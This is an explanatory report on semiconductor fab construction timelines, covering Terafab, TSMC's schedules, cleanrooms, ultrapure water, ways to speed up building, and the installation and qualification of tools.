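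These waits make the long schedules less useful for judging how much time automation could save. The Ohio fab's seven to nine years are poor evidence that fabs are slow to build, and faster construction would not have brought it into production in 2025 without customers or money. Fab 18 and Kumamoto are better guides to the working time, since neither had a known long pause. In a severe chip shortage, owners would have less reason to wait for customers. There are already signs of this at TSMC, which in October 2026 had nearly 20 fabs under construction and was bringing several of their dates forward.

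### Terafab, an unfinished test

SpaceX and Tesla, both Musk companies, announced their joint venture Terafab in March 2026, and construction began in Texas in August. On a SpaceX conference call on 20 October, Musk gave the third quarter of 2028 as the target for volume production (Cherney, *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*, 2026). That would be about 24 months after the start of construction, 4 months faster than Fab 18 and 19 months faster than TSMC's first Arizona fab. Musk called the schedule "very aggressive" (Reuters, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026).

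The site was at an early stage in the autumn. Jin (2026), in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, a Russian-language report of 27 September, describes photographs of poured concrete foundations, reinforcing steel ready for the next sections and a growing area of cleared land. This progress is roughly what one would expect a month or two into a fast project. It is little guide to the later stages, where TSMC lost almost half of its extra time in Arizona.

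The completed Terafab would be far larger than any existing fab. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports plans for 100 million square feet (9.3 million square metres) of manufacturing space and an initial investment of $16.8 billion. The floor area is about ten times what TSMC planned for the first three phases of Fab 18. The initial investment is less than the average cost of TSMC's first two Arizona fabs, which the company expected to cost about $40 billion together. It could pay for one sizeable fab at most, so the 2028 target can only refer to a small first part of the project.

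TSMC has been sceptical in public. Wei estimates two to three years for construction and one to two for the ramp. Counting from August 2026, construction would end between August 2028 and August 2029, and the ramp between 2029 and 2031. Taken literally, this rules out volume production in the third quarter of 2028. But TSMC itself has been faster than Wei's estimate. Fab 18 had its first tools in a year, and TSMC was selling chips from it in a little over two. The more serious objection is that TSMC did this with experienced workers, familiar contractors and a process it had developed itself, while Terafab's owners have never run a leading-edge fab.

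Terafab, a newcomer, also has to compete with every other chipmaker for tools. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, acknowledged on the October call that tools were in tight supply and said that TSMC works with its suppliers far in advance to prepare for this.

TSMC may be moving from criticizing Terafab to taking part in it. On that call, Wei said that the company was discussing with Terafab whether it could use the capacity. He said the talks were at an early stage and several arrangements were possible, but TSMC would have to operate the factory. Such an agreement would considerably improve Terafab's chances. It would also make the project a weaker test of whether a newcomer can move quickly, because staff from TSMC, the most experienced company in the business, would run the tools.

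The date when tools start moving in will be the first useful evidence of whether Terafab can meet its target. If Terafab needed 16 months from its first tools to volume production, as Fab 18 did, it would have to start moving tools in by April 2027, 8 months after construction began. If it could match the 10 to 13 months that TSMC plans for its second Arizona fab, the tools could arrive between July and October 2027. In that case, the building would have to be ready about as quickly as Fab 18's, and the tool stage would have to go as fast as TSMC hopes to go with a process it already knows. If the cleanroom were still empty at the end of 2027, the target would almost certainly be out of reach.

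Success should mean that Terafab is regularly producing working chips on a named leading-edge process by the end of September 2028, at a rate of at least several thousand wafers a month. Starting a first wafer, running a small pilot line or packaging chips made elsewhere wouldn't be enough. Tesla and SpaceX are to be the main users, so there may be no outside customer to confirm that the chips are good. The best evidence would be products on sale that contain Terafab chips.

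Even if Terafab began volume production a year late, in the third quarter of 2029, it would have taken about 36 months, 7 fewer than TSMC needed for its first fab in Arizona.

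## The building, its cleanroom and its utilities

TSMC took 12 to 20 months from groundbreaking to the first tools at Fab 18, Kumamoto and its first Arizona fab. Most of that time is needed because there is so much work to do. Waits that extra workers can't shorten, mainly for concrete to harden and new water pipes to become clean, probably account for about three months.

A large fab takes 30 to 40 million work hours to build, according to Exyte figures reported by Semiconductor Digest. Construction uses 600,000 cubic metres of concrete, 75,000 metric tons of steel reinforcement and 9,000 kilometres of cable. The cleanroom can cover 40,000 square metres, nearly six football pitches. Intel gives the same amounts of concrete, reinforcement and cable for one of its own factories, so the two lists probably have a common origin. Intel also lists 35,000 tons of structural steel.

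The work hours help explain the schedule. At 2,000 hours per person per year, 35 million hours spread over the 20 months of construction in the 48-month baseline would require about 10,500 people on average. Finishing in 10 months would require 21,000 people working in the same building. Some of these hours may belong to tool hookup, which would lower both headcounts.

Fab builders generally work from the bottom up and from the outside in, as an engineer at the design firm Jacobs told Semiconductor Engineering. They seldom publish how long each step takes.

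### Ground, concrete and frame

Crews first clear and level the site. The memory-chip maker Micron plans a campus of four fabs at Clay, New York, that will need about nine million cubic yards (7 million cubic metres) of fill, according to NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement*. Micron scheduled the ground clearing for the last months of the year, when the local bats hibernate, according to an appendix. Under such a restriction, a permit that arrives a few weeks late could delay clearing until the next winter.

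Excavation and foundations follow. Intel removes more than a million cubic metres of soil and rock for one factory. Pouring 600,000 cubic metres of concrete in a year would require deliveries from about 200 mixer trucks every day.

Concrete hardens through a reaction between cement and water that starts fast and then slows, so building can continue well before the standard 28-day strength test. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, sets the threshold for steel frames in *Site layout, site-specific erection plan and construction sequence*. A crew may start putting up steel once the concrete beneath it has reached 75% of its intended minimum strength or is strong enough to carry the loads. The contractor must show this with samples cured on site.

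A widely used formula from the American Concrete Institute gives an idea of the wait. For ordinary cement that stays moist,

**strength on day t ÷ strength on day 28 = t ÷ (4 + 0.85t)**

This gives 70% after 7 days and 75% after just over 8. With the institute's constants for rapid-hardening cement, concrete reaches 75% in five to six days. Cold weather slows the reaction, which is one reason the rule requires samples hardened in the same conditions as the building.

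Crews also pour a fab in sections and prepare the next section while the last one hardens, so hardening delays the project only where one level has to bear the weight of another. If five levels had to follow one another, waiting 8 days for each would add about six weeks, and waiting 28 days would add 20 weeks. An owner who builds on the concrete before the 28-day result accepts a small risk of having to strengthen or remove it with a frame already on top.

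### The vibration-resistant floor

Many fabs build the cleanroom floor as a waffle slab, a deep grid of concrete beams with openings that let air through. The grid is very stiff for its weight and stands on closely spaced columns, so it moves little when disturbed. For the most sensitive tools, designers typically limit the floor's vibration to a few micrometres per second.

Footsteps, motors and passing trains can shake a scanner enough to blur a pattern. Cheshire and Brown (2024), in *Structural Engineering’s Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design*, recommend stiffening the structure, hanging pipes on springs and putting the tools on special bases. They also recommend separating the large utility machinery from the cleanroom. This also helps the schedule, because a second crew can build the utility plant while the first works on the fab.

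### Enclosure and fit-out

The roof and walls have to be closed before crews can fit out the cleanroom, because rain and dust would spoil the filters and clean surfaces. Some large parts have to go in earlier. Exyte's *Delivering complex fabs with speed and precision* describes a fab in Dresden, Germany, where the company lowered finished sections of pipework up to 20 metres tall through the open roof and stacked them in shafts 45 metres high.

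Once the building is weathertight, crews seal the concrete, hang the ceiling grid, put up the walls and lay a raised floor of perforated panels above the slab. Sealing may have to wait, since makers of floor coatings commonly ask for about 28 days of curing so that moisture rising from fresh concrete doesn't lift the coating off. Workers start in ordinary site clothing, but the rules tighten as the room gets cleaner, and by the end they wear cleanroom suits and wipe down every part they bring in.

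Meanwhile, other crews install the ducts, pipes and cables. These mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems can account for about a quarter of a fab's construction cost, according to Yue's article for SEMI.

Micron's new fab in Boise, Idaho, shows how long fit-out can take. In July 2024 Micron expected to complete the shell in spring 2025, the last concrete pours that summer and tool installation in spring 2026, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* (2024). That schedule allowed about a year for fit-out and tool installation together. As of June 2026, the first tools were due later that year and Micron was aiming to produce its first wafers in mid-2027, a year later than planned, according to Construction Owners' *Micron’s Boise Megaproject Accelerates as First Chip Fab Nears Equipment Installation* (2026).

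### How a cleanroom works

A cleanroom removes particles by continually replacing its air. Fans above the ceiling push air through fine fibre filters and down past the tools. The air leaves through the perforated floor and the openings in the slab, then returns to the fans through shafts at the sides, passing cooling coils on the way. The downward flow carries particles away from the wafers before they can settle.

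The room also draws in fresh air to replace what the tools' exhaust removes. Fans supply slightly more air than the exhaust takes out, which keeps the pressure higher than in the surrounding rooms. The pressure difference between adjacent areas is often only around 10 pascals, or a ten-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, but that is enough to make air leak out of the cleanest area rather than into it when someone opens a door.

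The international standard ISO 14644-1 grades cleanrooms by the number of particles in each cubic metre of air. For class N, the limit on particles of diameter D micrometres or larger is

**maximum particles per cubic metre = 10^N × (0.1 ÷ D)^2.08**

| Class | Particles of 0.1 micrometres or more | Particles of 0.5 micrometres or more |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 1 | 10 | – |
| ISO 3 | 1,000 | 35 |
| ISO 5 | 100,000 | 3,520 |
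| ISO 6 | 1,000,000 | 35,200 |
| ISO 9 | – | 35,200,000 |

Each step down in ISO class cuts the particle limit tenfold. ASML says fab air is 10,000 times cleaner than outside air, which is a difference of four classes, for example between ISO 9 (close to ordinary air) and ISO 5.

The cleanroom in a modern fab can be less clean than the air around the wafers, because wafers travel in sealed carriers and each tool has a small enclosure with its own filtered air, called a minienvironment, where the carrier opens. Texas Instruments built its RFAB plant in Texas this way, with filters over only 25% of the cleanroom ceiling, according to R&D World. This design gives builders fewer filters to install and test.

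Particle filters don't stop gases, some of which can ruin a layer at a few parts per billion. Ammonia, a common example, comes from people, cleaning products and fresh concrete. It neutralises the acid that light creates in many photoresists, so the pattern develops badly. Fabs remove such gases with activated carbon or chemically treated filters, and builders have to choose paints and sealants that give off very little vapour.

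Temperature matters because silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius. A 300-millimetre wafer that warms by 1°C grows by 780 nanometres, hundreds of times the error the finest layers can tolerate. Exyte says cleanroom air can stay within 0.001°C of its target, which would change the wafer's width by less than a nanometre. Only the most sensitive areas are likely to need such control. Humidity has to stay within tenths of a percent, and some areas need air so dry that moisture would condense only at −50°C.

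### Ultrapure water

Fabs rinse wafers repeatedly, and anything dissolved in the water can stay on the wafer when it dries. Even drinking water contains far too much salt, silica and organic matter for this use. Micron's Boise plans include a building of about 340,000 square feet (32,000 square metres) for treating incoming water and wastewater.

Xylem's *Ultrapure Water for Microelectronics* groups the treatment into make-up, primary and polishing systems. The order varies from plant to plant, but a typical sequence is:

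1. Pretreatment filters out grit, softens the water and uses activated carbon to remove chlorine, which would damage the membranes in the next step.
2. In reverse osmosis, pumps force the water through membranes that hold back most of the dissolved salts and larger organic molecules.
3. Degassing units draw out oxygen and carbon dioxide through another kind of membrane, usually with a vacuum on the far side.
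4. Ultraviolet lamps break the remaining organic molecules into carbon dioxide and electrically charged fragments.
5. Ion-exchange resins capture those fragments and the last of the salts. The resins release hydrogen and hydroxide ions in exchange, which combine to form water.
6. Final filters catch particles, including bits of resin and dead bacteria.
7. Pumps circulate the water around the fab, and whatever the tools don't use goes back through the last treatment steps.

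The circulation never stops, because standing water dissolves material from the pipes and lets bacteria grow.

Operators check the water's purity partly by measuring its resistivity, or resistance to an electric current. Dissolved salts carry current, so purer water has a higher resistivity. Water with no impurities has a resistivity of 18.25 megohm-centimetres at 25°C, according to MKS's *Ultrapure Water for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, and the chip industry's 2015 guideline called for more than 18.0. One part per billion of table salt would lower the value to about 17.6, so water that meets the guideline can contain at most about a third of that much salt.

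Resistivity measurements don't detect particles or most organic matter, so these have separate limits. The targets below come from *Semiconductor Ultrapure Water Process* by Chiwatec, which sells water treatment equipment. Individual fabs set their own specifications.

| Property | Target |
|---|---|
| Resistivity at 25°C | At least 18.2 megohm-centimetres |
| Organic carbon | At most 1 part per billion |
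| Dissolved oxygen | At most 1 part per billion |
| Silica | At most 0.5 parts per billion |
| Each metal, such as sodium or iron | At most 0.01 parts per billion |
| Particles over 0.05 micrometres | At most 1 per litre |
| Bacteria | At most 0.1 colonies per 100 millilitres |

### Why new pipes need flushing

A treatment plant can produce good water long before good water reaches the tools, because new pipes contaminate it. In the early 1980s chipmakers used PVC pipes with glued joints, and residue from the glue got into the water, according to Ultrapure Water's *What Are the Purity Requirements for Microelectronics UPW Piping Distribution Systems*. Today's pipes are often made of PVDF, a purer plastic, but they still release impurities from the material and dirt left from construction, according to a 2017 patent application by Guo, Li and colleagues, *Rapid Cleaning Method For Ultrapure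 Water Piping System*. Wilkinson warns in *Using SEMI F57 compliance to improve semiconductor fluid-handling systems* that this leaching can delay the start-up of a tool or a whole fab.

Flushing takes so long partly because impurities deep in the pipe wall have to diffuse to the surface. While the wall still holds plenty of an impurity, the release rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so a pipe would release about a tenth as much on day 100 as on day 1. Pumping more water through dilutes the impurity but does little to draw it out of the plastic.

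Exyte's Dresden team found from experience that an ultrapure water system can take up to eight weeks to meet its specification. The team planned backwards from the date when engineers would need the water to qualify tools and installed a temporary system early, which protected the schedule.

Chemical cleaning can also help a new ultrapure water system reach the required purity sooner. Okumura and Ohmi (2003) report in *Build-up technology of a new ultrapure water supplying system* that one system took a month to do so, mainly because the particle count fell slowly. Washing the pipes with an alkaline solution before the usual hydrogen peroxide cut the time to about ten days. Guo and colleagues followed an alkaline wash with an acid one for the same purpose.

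### Gases, chemicals, exhaust and power

Fabs make some gases on site because they use so much of them. The Boise plans include a gas plant with two columns 185 feet (56 metres) tall that will separate nitrogen, oxygen and other gases from the air. MKS's *Semiconductor Fab Utilities Overview* lists nitrogen and argon among the main bulk gases. Other gases arrive in cylinders or tanks, and many are toxic or catch fire on contact with air.

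The pipes for these gases are mostly polished stainless steel with welded joints. Crews test them for leaks and then purge them, sending clean, dry gas through until almost no air, moisture or dust comes out the far end. A dangerous gas can enter the pipes only after the leak detectors, exhaust ducts and gas-cleaning equipment are working. Similarly, the double-walled pipes and drains for liquid chemicals must be ready before the first delivery.

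A fab needs electricity before almost everything else. Temporary power is enough for cranes and welders, but full-scale tests of the chillers and fans usually need the permanent supply. Micron expects each fab at Clay to use about 400 megawatts, and it looked for a site with a supply of at least 345 kilovolts and two separate feeds. Even a short outage can be expensive. According to NIST, a lightning strike in 2019 cut power to a Japanese chipmaker for 13 minutes, which affected about 25% of its output for that quarter and cost an estimated $250 million.

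### Commissioning and the remaining waits

During commissioning, engineers start up the building's systems and prove that they work together. They begin with power, cooling and compressed air, because the other systems depend on them. They start the fans next, and the cleanroom can then settle at its required temperature, humidity and pressure. The tools that will heat the room haven't arrived yet, so engineers often use electric heaters instead. Exyte also simulates the systems during design, so its engineers can find some faults before anything is built.

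The cleanroom then needs certification, for which inspectors look for leaks around the filters, measure airflow and pressure, and count particles. ISO 14644-1 requires at least 27 sampling points for every 1,000 square metres of a large room, or 1,080 points for 40,000 square metres. At one minute per point, counting would take 18 hours with one particle counter or about two hours with ten, plus the time to move them. Most of the certification time goes into finding and fixing faults and repeating the tests.

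The waits for air and gas have very short physical minimums. If the air in the cleanroom changed every 40 seconds and mixed evenly, with perfect filters and no new dust, the particle count would fall by a factor of 10,000 in about six minutes. Dry gas can also sweep the air out of a pipe in minutes. Purging takes longer because water clings to the steel, but crews can drive it off faster by heating the pipe, so the purge time is a current-method minimum.

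The waits for water pipes and concrete are both the shortest that current methods allow. Better cleaning chemicals can shorten the wait for pipes. Part of the wait for concrete is a precaution, because the 75% rule includes a safety margin.

The minimum time for certification depends almost entirely on how much risk the owner will accept. An owner could let tools in before the final tests, and some do when the schedule is tight, but a contaminated tool may cost more than the time saved is worth. Owners face a similar choice about whether to prove that each utility connection point meets its specification before installing tools, a step Wachsnicht treats as essential.

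In the 48-month baseline, six weeks for concrete to harden and eight weeks to flush pipes would take up about three of the 20 months of construction, even if no other work happened at the same time. Most of the other 17 months would go to digging, pouring, lifting, welding and wiring.

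## Ways to build the factory faster

Most of a fab's construction time is work rather than waiting, so owners have some room to shorten it, mainly in five ways. Crews can work in shifts around the clock. Builders can start on the foundations while engineers are still designing the rest. Workshops elsewhere can prefabricate parts of the building as modules. An owner can put up an empty shell before customers have ordered any chips, or avoid most of the construction by reusing an existing building or cleanroom.

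Some of these methods bring chips sooner without shortening lead time as measured from groundbreaking, because they move work to before that date.

| Method | From the decision to add capacity to volume production | From groundbreaking to volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock shifts | Shorter | Shorter |
| Starting before the design is finished | Shorter | The same, or longer if there is rework |
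| Prefabricated modules | Shorter | Shorter, partly because some work comes earlier |
| Shells built ahead of demand | Much shorter | Longer if the shell stands empty |
| Reusing a building or cleanroom | Much shorter | No groundbreaking |

### Round-the-clock shifts

A construction site that runs one ten-hour shift five days a week is active for 50 of the week's 168 hours. Running two such shifts every day raises that to 140. The job still takes the same number of work hours, so finishing sooner requires more workers, but they don't all have to fit into the building at once. With two equal shifts, only half of the 21,000 people needed to build the baseline fab in 10 months would be on site at any time.

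Building around the clock doesn't speed up construction in proportion to the extra hours, because concrete hardens no faster, deliveries and inspections have to continue at night, and each shift has to find out where the last one stopped. Round-the-clock shifts can explain only part of the 11-month gap between Taiwan and the US in Exyte's construction averages, since the crews and suppliers differ too. Europe, where crews don't build around the clock either, averages the same 24 months as the US, while Singapore and Malaysia average 16, according to Tom's Hardware. Crews working day and night in Kumamoto had the fab ready for its first tools only two months sooner than the crews at TSMC's first Arizona fab.

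If crews also work at night, the owner has to pay for night wages, lighting and a second set of supervisors. Tired workers also make more mistakes, and a bad weld in a gas pipe can delay construction by more time than the night shift saved.

### Practised crews

Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte considers experience the main reason for Taiwan's speed, according to TechSpot. Drawings there show about half as much as Western ones, which shortens both design and construction. Blaschitz also praises the local supply chain. A US company's very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months, which suggests that much of the speed comes from the local builders rather than the owner.

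TSMC is trying to apply this experience abroad. In March 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's claim that TSMC had cut its overseas building time from about six quarters to four or five. In the US, building time had reportedly fallen from about three years for the first fab to between one and a half and two years. TSMC was also planning to send more specialists in cleanroom systems to Arizona.

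The six quarters match Kumamoto's 18 months, but the US figures are hard to reconcile with the known dates. The first Arizona fab received its first tools after 20 months, and the third is due to receive them after 29. Perhaps the newspaper's sources were counting to a later milestone. The fourth fab, which TSMC began building in April 2026, will be a better test. If building now takes 18 to 24 months, it should be ready for tools between October 2027 and April 2028.

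### Starting before the design is finished

In each region Exyte covers, construction starts after the shortest time in the range given for permitting and design. If design work continues until the longest time in that range, the overlap saves six months in the US, seven in Taiwan, and eight in Europe and South-East Asia. Without the overlap, the US total would be 44 months instead of 38. The saving is smaller if the ranges mainly reflect differences between projects.

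Overlapping design and construction lets an owner break ground earlier, but it doesn't speed up the stages that follow, and rework may slow them. An owner who waited for every drawing before breaking ground could therefore report a shorter lead time, measured from groundbreaking, and still get its chips later.

The overlap is usually worth the risk. If it saves six months, the chance of a full year's rework would have to reach 50% to cancel the expected gain. The risk is higher for a fab with a new process, because its tool list is more likely to change.

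### Digital models and AI scheduling

Digital models could reduce that rework. Blaschitz recommends "virtual commissioning", in which engineers build a digital twin (a working computer model of the plant) during design and use it to test the plant's start-up. They might find a duct that runs through a pipe, or a chiller too small for its load, while they can still fix the problem by changing a drawing. A fab with 2,000 tools and about 50 connections per tool has some 100,000 connections to check.

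Exyte designs fabs, so it has an interest in recommending more design work, and the accounts of Blaschitz's talk include no measured saving. The method requires more detail before construction than Taiwan's builders need, so it should help most where crews have never built a fab and need the model to make up for their inexperience.

AI scheduling has equally little measured evidence for it. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* describes "generative scheduling", in which software models the physical limits on the work, such as how many crews fit into a space and which tasks must come first. Planners change the number of workers, the access routes or the start-up order, and the software compares the resulting schedules. They can repeat this whenever a delivery is late. McKinsey gives no figure for the time saved.

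A simpler method is a "control tower", a shared digital platform that tracks a project's progress and risks. According to McKinsey, a control tower and related management measures helped a company take eight weeks off a recent fab project. McKinsey doesn't name the client and sells this kind of service, and a progress tracker doesn't necessarily use AI. Taken at face value, the saving is about 9% of the 20 months of construction in the baseline.

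With experienced people and a well-rehearsed sequence of work, TSMC had its first tools in Fab 18 eight months sooner than the baseline. This gives a rough idea of how much time better planning could save. Software that planned as well as those people could save a less experienced builder some of those eight months. TSMC would gain less because it already has the experience, and better planning would not reduce the number of pipes to weld for any builder.

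### Prefabricated modules

With prefabrication, a workshop can assemble a set of pumps and pipes on a steel frame while crews at the site are still pouring the floor it will stand on. Tasks can run at the same time instead of one after another, and fewer people have to work in the same space. McKinsey's examples include precast concrete, utility equipment on frames and preassembled cleanrooms. Another example is the stacked pipe sections at Exyte's Dresden project.

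Moving half of the mechanical, electrical and plumbing work to workshops might shorten the baseline's 17 months of construction work by about two months. This rough estimate assumes that these systems take a quarter of the work hours, in line with their share of the cost, so the work on site falls by an eighth. It also assumes that the number of people on site stays the same. Moving more of the structure off site would save more time.

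McKinsey warns that the investment in prefabrication can take a long time to pay back, because the owner has to manage many small production sites, more complicated transport and more quality checks. Transport also limits the size of the modules. In the US, a lorry load wider than 8.5 feet (2.6 metres) generally needs a special permit, and a tall one needs a route without low bridges. Prefabrication makes it harder to start building before the design is finished, because a workshop can't begin a module until engineers have fixed its dimensions. McKinsey recommends using the same modules in successive fabs, which would ease this problem.

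Nanotronics, a New York company, has proposed taking prefabrication much further. Its Cubefabs would be small chip factories built from prefabricated units and expanded by adding more. The company has aimed them at simpler products that need no EUV scanners, such as gallium oxide power chips. Even a successful Cubefab would therefore be weak evidence that builders could use the same method for a leading-edge fab, which needs a vibration-resistant floor and thousands of tonnes of steel.

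### Empty shells and ready land

An owner can also build the shell before it knows when it will need the space, and put off most of the spending until customers commit. Exyte puts the building at $4–6 billion of a fab's total cost of more than $20 billion.

TSMC's second Arizona fab shows the benefit of having a building ready, whether or not the company planned the wait. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that the structure was already standing when American customers urged TSMC to speed up. If TSMC had broken ground only in January 2026, when it moved up the production date, and had taken 43 months, as it did with the first fab, production would have started in August 2029. The existing building therefore brought production forward by about two years, even though the fab's lead time from groundbreaking was long.

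The main cost is idle capital. At an interest rate of 8%, a $5 billion building costs $400 million for each year it stands empty. The building may also become outdated, because later tools can need more power, more height or a stiffer floor. Customers may take years to arrive, as they did for Samsung at Taylor.

On TSMC's April 2026 call, an analyst asked whether the company would build extra cleanroom space in advance. C.C. Wei replied that TSMC was working with builders and equipment suppliers to bring existing schedules forward, but he did not promise to build extra space in advance. In July, he gave investors a reason for caution when he said that each customer tries to give an honest forecast, but the forecasts add up to more than the true demand.

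Preparing land is cheaper than building a shell, and it saves time before groundbreaking. Tainan's city government had zoned industrial land near the science park before TSMC asked for it. When the company's construction team visited the mayor in late 2025, the city could hand over a site within three months, according to *台積電宣布台南再建3奈米廠 南市府承諾加速行政程序、完善產業配套* (蔡, 2026, in Chinese). They signed a land-use contract in June 2026, and TSMC has since started building an N2 fab there. The project also needed an environmental review. In February, TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds up Expansion in Taiwan* (2026) relayed a forecast that construction could begin in May if the review finished in April, so the review may have affected the start date more than the land did.

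### An early start in Tainan

Early work like this can make a fab seem much faster to build than it is, if the time is counted from the announcement. On a call in April 2026, TSMC announced a new N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2027, only 9 to 14 months later. In October it was still on schedule, according to 张雅琦. TSMC gave no groundbreaking date on the call, but the project must have had a long head start. If the fab took 28 months from groundbreaking to volume production, as Fab 18 did, groundbreaking would have been between September 2024 and February 2025. Alternatively, TSMC may have fitted out a structure already on the site.

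TSMC's other recent fabs in Taiwan didn't have shorter lead times either. Construction of its first two N2 sites, Fab 20 in Hsinchu and Fab 22 in Kaohsiung, began in October 2022, according to SemiWiki. Tool installation started 17 months later at Fab 20 and 25 months later at Fab 22, compared with 12 months at Fab 18. N2 production began about 37 months after construction did. The new process may not have been ready any sooner, so building faster may have had little benefit.

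The number of fabs TSMC builds at once has clearly grown. A company vice president told a 2025 symposium that TSMC had built an average of three factories a year from 2017 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, and planned nine for 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). Building in parallel adds capacity faster once the fabs open, but it doesn't bring the first of them into production any sooner.

### Reusing existing factories

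The quickest way to get more chips is often to use a cleanroom that is already running. TSMC, for example, has converted N5 tools to N3 and shares capacity among its N7, N5 and N3 lines. The building, utilities and many of the tool connections are already in place, which avoids nearly all of the baseline's 20 months of construction.

TSMC's sales suggest how much output existing sites can add. N3 made up 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 33% in the third, while total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, N3 revenue grew by about 70% in six months. None of the three N3 fabs in TSMC's expansion plan had opened by then. Conversion was only one cause of the growth, since TSMC was also getting more wafers from its existing lines, and prices or the mix of products may have changed. N5 revenue stayed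 roughly level, but in the long run, tools moved to N3 can't also make N5 wafers.

Older buildings are harder to reuse for leading-edge wafers. TSMC plans to wind down Fab 2 and Fab 5, which process 150- and 200-millimetre wafers, and use the space to support leading-edge products, but it hasn't said what will go there. Buildings designed for small wafers are unlikely to have the floors, ceiling heights and power supply that EUV scanners need, so packaging or other supporting work seems more likely.

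Packaging, which joins finished chips into a working product, needs less demanding conditions than chipmaking. TSMC's AP8 packaging plant is a former Innolux display factory, and Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) forecasts that it will process more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. TrendForce has reported a rumour that TSMC might buy two factories from AUO, another display maker. These conversions matter for AI because packaging is also in short supply. Wei said in July that tight packaging capacity at TSMC was limiting customers' growth.

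Memory makers have bought entire fabs to save time. In January 2026, Micron signed a letter of intent to pay $1.8 billion for the chipmaker Powerchip's fab in Tongluo, Taiwan. Micron expected substantial memory production there from the second half of 2027, 18 to 23 months after the letter. That is faster than Fab 18, although Micron still has to install and qualify its own tools.

A buyer takes on whatever is wrong with the building, such as old pipes, a weak floor or an awkward layout, and may have to wait for the seller to move out. Suitable buildings are also limited in number, and once chipmakers have converted them, further growth depends on new construction.

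## Installing, connecting and qualifying the tools

Once the building is ready for equipment, the owner installs up to 2,000 tools, connects them and shows that each one works. The 48-month baseline allows 10 months for this. Installing an ordinary tool involves only a few days of waiting for physical processes, such as a vacuum forming or metal reaching an even temperature. The rest of the time goes to work, repeated tests and waiting for people. A single EUV scanner takes several months to install.

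### From the dock to power-up

Most tools arrive in tens of crates, according to Hamling's *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*, written for the consultancy Deloitte. At the dock, movers look for signs that a crate was dropped or tipped on the way, then strip off the outer packaging. They wipe the machine down in an intermediate room and remove the last wrapping in the cleanroom. Planners have to choose the route long before the tools arrive, because every door, lift and stretch of floor on it must be able to take the largest tool.

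The raised cleanroom floor can't carry a heavy tool, so crews usually bolt a steel base to the slab beneath and set the tool on that. They level the tool so that the robots inside can place wafers to within a fraction of a millimetre, and they brace it against earthquakes. Its support equipment goes in the sub-fab.

Electricians and pipefitters then hook the tool up. To test a gas line for leaks, the pipefitters pump the air out, spray helium around each joint and check whether any gets in. Maryland NanoCenter's *Bringing FabLab Processing Tools and Processes On Line* (2005), a checklist for a university chip laboratory, limits leaks to about a billionth of a cubic centimetre of helium per second. At that rate, one cubic centimetre would take more than 30 years to leak through.

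Engineers then switch the tool on in stages, turning on the dangerous supplies last. The *Equipment Commissioning Procedure* (2025) from NY Creates, which runs chip research sites in New York State, requires three sign-offs. Electricians first check the wiring, grounding and labels. After the first sign-off, the tool can receive electricity, vacuum and harmless gases and liquids, enough to check whether its robots move and its pumps turn.

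Before the second sign-off, engineers test the gas detectors, exhaust, drains and emergency stop. They also test every interlock, a device that shuts something off when conditions become unsafe, such as when someone opens a panel. Toxic or flammable gases can enter the tool only after this sign-off, and process engineers can then start work on it. The third sign-off comes when the crews have fixed every remaining defect.

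Turning on a tool's cooling water at NY Creates takes two technicians. One opens the valves gradually while the other watches the pressure in the rest of the system, because an empty pipe that fills too fast could take water from tools already running. The installers have to request each turn-on at least "48 business hours" ahead, presumably two working days. A tool that needs three turn-ons, one after another, could therefore spend more than a week waiting for appointments.

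### Calibration, test wafers and matching

The supplier's engineers usually do the first calibration. They set where the robots pick up and put down wafers, and adjust the gas flows, temperatures and pressures until the readings are right. The chipmaker's engineers then test the tool on actual wafers.

The Maryland checklist calls for 1,000 wafer transfers to test the robot's reliability, with particle counts before and after. It also requires at least 20 runs with the finished recipe to establish how much the results normally vary, so that staff can later recognise an abnormal one. Tests at a leading-edge fab would be more demanding than those at a university laboratory in 2005, but of the same kind.

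A tool that passed every test at the first attempt could finish in less than a week. At one transfer a minute, 1,000 transfers take about 17 hours, and 20 one-hour runs take another 20 hours. But new tools often fail a test. A high particle count might come from a scratched robot arm, a dirty valve or a bad seal, and engineers have to repeat some of the tests after each repair.

A fab has many copies of most tools, and a wafer should come out the same whichever copy it goes through. Engineers therefore match each new tool to its "sister" tools by running the same recipe on both and comparing the results. The number of wafers they need depends on how small a difference matters. By a common statistical rule,

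**wafers per tool ≈ 16 × (normal variation ÷ difference to detect)²**

where the normal variation is the standard deviation from wafer to wafer. (The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference.) If the difference is as large as the normal variation, 16 wafers on each tool are enough. Detecting a difference half that size takes 64 wafers, and a quarter of that size takes 256.

Running 64 wafers takes a few hours on many tools, so finding a mismatch is usually quicker than fixing it. Two etchers may differ because of a worn part, a slightly different pump or a sensor that reads half a degree too high. Small differences between scanners' optics can keep a layer printed on one machine from lining up with a layer printed on another. A fab can avoid this by sending each wafer back to the same scanner for its critical layers, but then wafers may queue for one machine while another sits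 idle.

When the tool matches well enough, engineers release it to production. The fab's software can then send it customers' wafers.

### How long one tool takes

An ordinary tool takes several weeks to install, according to Hamling. Qualification can add a few days if the tool is another copy of a familiar one, or months if it is a new model.

An EUV scanner takes much longer. One of the fastest known installations was at Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that the government is backing to make 2-nanometre chips. Rapidus began installing its first scanner in December 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus is first Japanese company to install ASML's cutting-edge EUV machine*, the 71-tonne machine is assembled in four stages, and the company expected to finish within the month. The scanner printed its first pattern on 1 April 2025. TrendForce relayed a claim by the chief executive, Atsuyoshi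 Koike, that nobody had done this within three months of delivery before.

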